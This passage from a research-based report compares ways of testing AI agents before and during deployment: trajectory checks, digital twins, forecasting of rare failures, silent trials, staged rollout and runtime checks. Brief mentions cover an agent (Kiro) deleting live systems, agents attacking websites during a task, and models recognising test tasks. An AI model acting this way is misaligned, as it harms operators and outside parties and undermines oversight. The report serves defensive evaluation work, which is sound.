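Every component could pass its own test, because the retrieval tool returns a well-formed record, the classifier reaches its accuracy target and the message reads well. The run is still dangerous, but the check on the age of the results stops it before the agent drafts any advice. The later rows describe what would happen without that check.

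Mirto and colleagues say that the case is not evidence and that the limits are only examples. A 60-minute limit would block most potassium orders on the many wards where staff take routine blood samples once a day. They also note that a recent result can be wrong and an old one still valid. They recommend trying each limit on replayed or simulated runs and counting both the false blocks and the misses.

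Ghafouri's experiment provides better evidence for the general idea of checking trajectories, because automated judges could reliably distinguish faulty runs from correct ones only after they saw the record's responses as well as the agent's answer. This approach requires storing every step and writing rules for each kind of task. A trajectory also contains only what reached the agent. A rule that required a kidney result would detect that it was missing, but no check on the trajectory could show what the result was.

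### Trying a change on a digital twin

A digital twin is a model that a network operator keeps up to date with a particular live network. Engineers can apply a change to the twin and see what breaks before applying it to the real network.

Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications company, tried this after an outage. Engineers had made a routine change to improve traffic flow. The change had passed tests in the company's physical laboratory, but those tests had not covered its effect on a dependent service. It lacked a route metric, a number that routers use to compare paths, for routes passing from one part of the network to another. This caused a forwarding loop, in which routers keep sending the same traffic back to one another so that it never arrives.

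Carofiglio, d’Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Driving autonomous network operations*, describe how Swisscom and the equipment maker Cisco then recreated the outage in a four-month trial:

1. They loaded data on the real network's equipment, settings and current state into a map of how everything depends on everything else.
2. An engineer described the change in ordinary language.
3. One agent used the map to work out which devices and services the change could affect.
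4. Another agent wrote tests for those particular risks.
5. A third applied the change to a copy of the network and ran the tests, using a formal verification tool to check the routing.
6. The tests failed and pointed to the misconfiguration. After a correction, they all passed.

Employees of Cisco and Swisscom wrote this account, and Cisco intends to build the system into its products. They already knew about the fault and designed the trial around it. The trial therefore shows that the twin was accurate enough to reproduce one outage, but not that it would have predicted the outage.

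A fairer test would use 1,000 past changes without telling the system's builders which ones had caused trouble. If five had, and the twin flagged all five along with 2% of the harmless changes, about 20 of its 25 warnings would be false. The published account has no such figures. It also doesn't show that the agents were necessary, since a formal tool could perhaps find a forwarding loop from the configuration files alone. Outshift by Cisco, the unit that built the system, said afterwards that the companies were still exploring how to use parts of it in Swisscom's operations.

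A digital twin is expensive to maintain because someone has to keep updating it to match a network that changes every day. It can also miss failures that depend on load or timing, such as the collapse of Amazon's EC2 service.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When a failure is too rare to appear in a test, researchers can still use a language model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one particular harmful output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest such probability in a set of prompts grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

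An invented example shows the pattern:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | forecast |

The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the pattern predicts that a set of 100,000 prompts would include one that fails one time in ten.

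To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n prompts should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds, so they set S equal to 1/n and solve:

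ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The forecasting method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

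Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a serious weakness in the method. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they used it to forecast the chance that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

A forecast can fail when the test lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose one prescription request in 2,000 involves a drug that the agent handles badly. A test of 250 requests has an 88% chance of containing no such request, and the fitted line would then describe only the other drugs. No forecasting formula can correct for this if the common cases carry no information about the rare one.

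Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a password-guarding game and 14 in a simulated maze with traps. Without a safeguard, the training also made the model more dangerous, raising the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. They fixed this by ignoring any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk.

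Other researchers estimate how often a model fails on one fixed input, since a single attempt can miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was sent once. When each was sent 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

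To avoid so many repeats, they use importance sampling. They alter the model so that it fails more often, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose an agent orders a tenfold overdose once in 100,000 runs and the altered version does so once in 10. In 1,000 runs, the altered version would produce about 100 overdoses. Counting each as 0.0001 of a failure gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, for the original agent. Testing the original agent directly would take about 300,000 runs by the rule of three.

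Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than simple repetition would require. They also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the risk by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be wrong for another.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as simple repetition in the settings that were easiest to verify. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it doesn't need examples of the failure to start with.

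Yang and colleagues had agents in mind, but they tested two small models on text. None of these studies measured how often an agent files a wrong order or breaks a network. Both importance-sampling methods require access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. All of these methods require the tester to define the failure first, so they can't discover a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

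### Silent trials and staged rollout

In a silent trial, the agent receives real cases and makes decisions, but its software records the actions instead of carrying them out. A hospital could run the potassium agent this way for three months and compare its orders with what the doctors ordered. The cases would include the unusual patients that public test sets leave out, and no patient would be at risk. The main drawback is the time experts need to review the disagreements, since the doctor may have been wrong.

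OpenAI similarly tests a new model on old conversations by removing the previous model's last reply, having the new model write one, and counting how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a study of about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behavior. The forecasts typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5, although the worst were off by a factor of around 10. Williams (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that public chat collections also give useful forecasts, so outside researchers can use the method without a company's private data.

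Realistic cases also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional benchmark tasks as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

The method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss failures that a busy agent could produce every few days.

Agents are also harder to test silently because each step depends on the result of the one before. If a hospital withholds an order, the agent still needs a reply from the record system, and a made-up success message would hide the server's rejections, as it did in MedAgentBench. When OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding runs by its employees' agents, it used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. Once that model had access to the original files and past responses, a model classifying runs as simulated or real did little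 better than chance. A silent trial of a network repair is less informative, because nobody can see whether the repair would have worked.

Staged rollout then lets the agent act, first on a few cases and later on more. Reid and colleagues recommend increasing exposure to possible harm gradually, from simulation to live use. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose decision points that a system can pass only with specified evidence. They place healthcare and critical infrastructure in the highest of four risk tiers, and acknowledge that nobody has tested their framework in practice.

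The rule of three can help to set the size of a stage. After n cases without a serious error, the expected number of serious errors in a next stage of m cases could still be as high as

3m / n

Utah's agreement moves from 250 patients to 1,000, so even a first phase with no serious errors would be compatible with 12 in the second. If each new stage were only as large as all the earlier ones combined, that number would be three at every stage, but going from 250 cases to more than 100,000 would take nine such stages.

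A stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear, which could take months for a wrongly renewed drug. Good results on the easiest cases, where Malik advises operators to start, are weak evidence of how an agent will perform on harder ones.

### Checks while the agent is running

A runtime check examines each action just before it takes effect and can block it. Like the rule against deleting anything in active use, it doesn't require anyone to predict why the agent might go wrong.

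Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, derive such rules from an adapted form of STPA. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting that clashes with a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. They propose four kinds of rule, which could apply to potassium orders as follows:

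- Block any order if there is no recent kidney result.
- Require a follow-up blood test after every order.
- Allow the protocol's standard dose without confirmation when the level is low and the kidneys are healthy.
- Ask a pharmacist to confirm the order if the patient takes another drug that raises potassium.

A separate program has to enforce the rules so that the agent can't ignore them. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built such a program for a working agent, but they checked their calendar rules in a formal model. The checker quickly found ways for private information to leak when the rules were left out. With the rules in place, it found none in the runs it covered, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

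*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews runtime checks for telecommunications. One established design, Simplex, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. When the advanced controller is about to do something unsafe, the simple one takes over. For a mobile network, the simple controller might restore a fixed set of antenna settings that gives slower but reliable service.

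Belter and Głąbowski also distinguish between using a digital twin to predict what an action would do and deciding whether to allow that action now. Suppose an energy-saving agent gets approval to switch off an antenna because a neighbouring antenna has spare capacity. Before it acts, another agent moves a crowd's traffic to the neighbouring antenna. The approval was correct when the agent received it but is now dangerous, like the old plan that the slow Enactor applied in the DynamoDB outage. Belter and Głąbowski suggest storing each decision with the assumptions behind it and checking the decision again whenever an assumption changes.

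This is difficult in practice. Some radio controllers work in cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second, which leaves little time for a check. A language model's assumptions are hard to extract, and someone has to decide which of two equally important agents should give way when they conflict. The paper presents an initial design and lists experiments as future work.

Runtime checks can also cause harm. During the October outage, an automatic safeguard at Amazon removed working load balancers. A rule that blocks a potassium order leaves the patient's potassium low, so the rule also has to alert a person. Rules can also stop only the kinds of action that someone thought to forbid.

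Mirto and colleagues add that a check should block a clearly unsafe action without waiting for the agent's error rate to rise. In another of their invented cases, 2 of an agent's 25 recommendations are unsafe. That is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%.

### Which methods would have found which failures

The judgements in the table are the author's own, made with hindsight. A method "finds" a failure if it would have revealed that kind of failure in time to prevent it or limit the harm, even without predicting when it would happen. A runtime check counts as finding a failure if it would have blocked the action. "Copy" means a digital twin, an emulated network or a test version of a record system.

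| Case | Would have found it | Might have found it | Would not have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's missing laboratory results | Hazard analysis: the drawing shows no laboratory results reaching the agent. Fault injection: the agent would renew a drug for a test patient with failing kidneys. | Silent trial: only if reviewers saw the full record. Trajectory and runtime checks: only if a rule required blood tests. Staged rollout: harm may appear too slowly. | Reruns: the same facts are missing every time. Forecasting: the agent's output gives no sign of danger. Copy: nobody can copy a patient. |
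| Small models' varying orders | Reruns: they revealed it. Trajectory checks: the agent reports finishing without a required order. Silent trial and staged rollout: most runs failed, so a few dozen cases would be enough. Hazard analysis: it lists missing and wrong orders. | Runtime checks: they can reject a wrong code but may not notice a missing order. Copy: a test server would reject misdirected orders only. | Fault injection: the orders vary without a planted error. Forecasting: it is meant for failures too rare to count. |
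| False diabetes diagnosis in London | Hazard analysis: it asks what happens if someone saves the wrong draft. | Trajectory and runtime checks: only if they compared the summary with a readable letter. Fault injection: blank test letters might produce invented summaries. Silent trial, staged rollout and reruns: only if they included a similar letter. | Copy: it would not reproduce a distracted worker. Forecasting: nobody knows which input to score. |
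| Pythia's loss of sensitivity | Trajectory checks: the results of each round show the collapse. Runtime checks: a rule could refuse any version that finds no known cases. Fault injection: such a version would miss added notes with obvious brain fog. | Hazard analysis: a team might not think of revisions as the cause. Silent trial and staged rollout: 100 notes contain only about three cases. Reruns: only if they repeated the whole revision process. | Forecasting: about six cases are too few to extrapolate from. Copy: the failure doesn't depend on the record system. |
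| Otter at the Ontario hospital | Hazard analysis: it asks who can still use an invitation. Fault injection: a test account for a former employee could still join. | Runtime checks: a virtual lobby works only if the host looks at who is waiting. | Trajectory checks, reruns, forecasting, copy, silent trial and staged rollout: the hospital didn't know about Otter, and Otter worked as intended. |
| Medicare portal | Fault injection: mock websites that always refuse would reveal attacks, given enough runs. Trajectory checks: runs in May already contained attacks. Runtime checks: they could block access to all but approved websites. | Hazard analysis: a team might not expect a statistics question to lead to an attack. Silent trial: only if the simulated websites refused requests. Reruns: attacks may be rare on any one task. Forecasting: nobody has shown that it works for such agents. | Staged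 rollout: the failure is probably too rare for small stages. Copy: OpenAI can't copy every website. |
| DynamoDB | Runtime checks: a check for active use, made in the same operation as the deletion, would block it. | Hazard analysis: it asks about late plans, but the existing check may have seemed sufficient. Fault injection and copy: only if a delay occurred at the right moment. | Reruns, silent trial and staged rollout: the harmful sequence is too rare. Trajectory checks: ordinary runs contain no error. Forecasting: these methods score language models. |
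| Cost Explorer | Hazard analysis: it asks what each role could delete by mistake. Runtime checks: a rule could block the deletion of live systems. | Reruns, copy and fault injection: Kiro might choose deletion in some trials. Silent trial and trajectory checks: only if Kiro proposed deletion while someone was checking. Forecasting: only if someone could score how close Kiro comes to deleting. | Staged rollout: with the same role, Kiro could delete a live system in the first stage. |
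| Network agents' false alarms | Fault injection: false tickets revealed it. Copy: the agents failed on healthy emulated networks. Silent trial and staged rollout: false alarms are common. Trajectory checks: the agents had already disproved the reported symptom. Hazard analysis: it asks about unnecessary repairs. | Runtime checks: they could block a repair when no test confirms a fault. Reruns: an agent may give the same wrong answer each time. | Forecasting: false alarms are common enough to count directly. |
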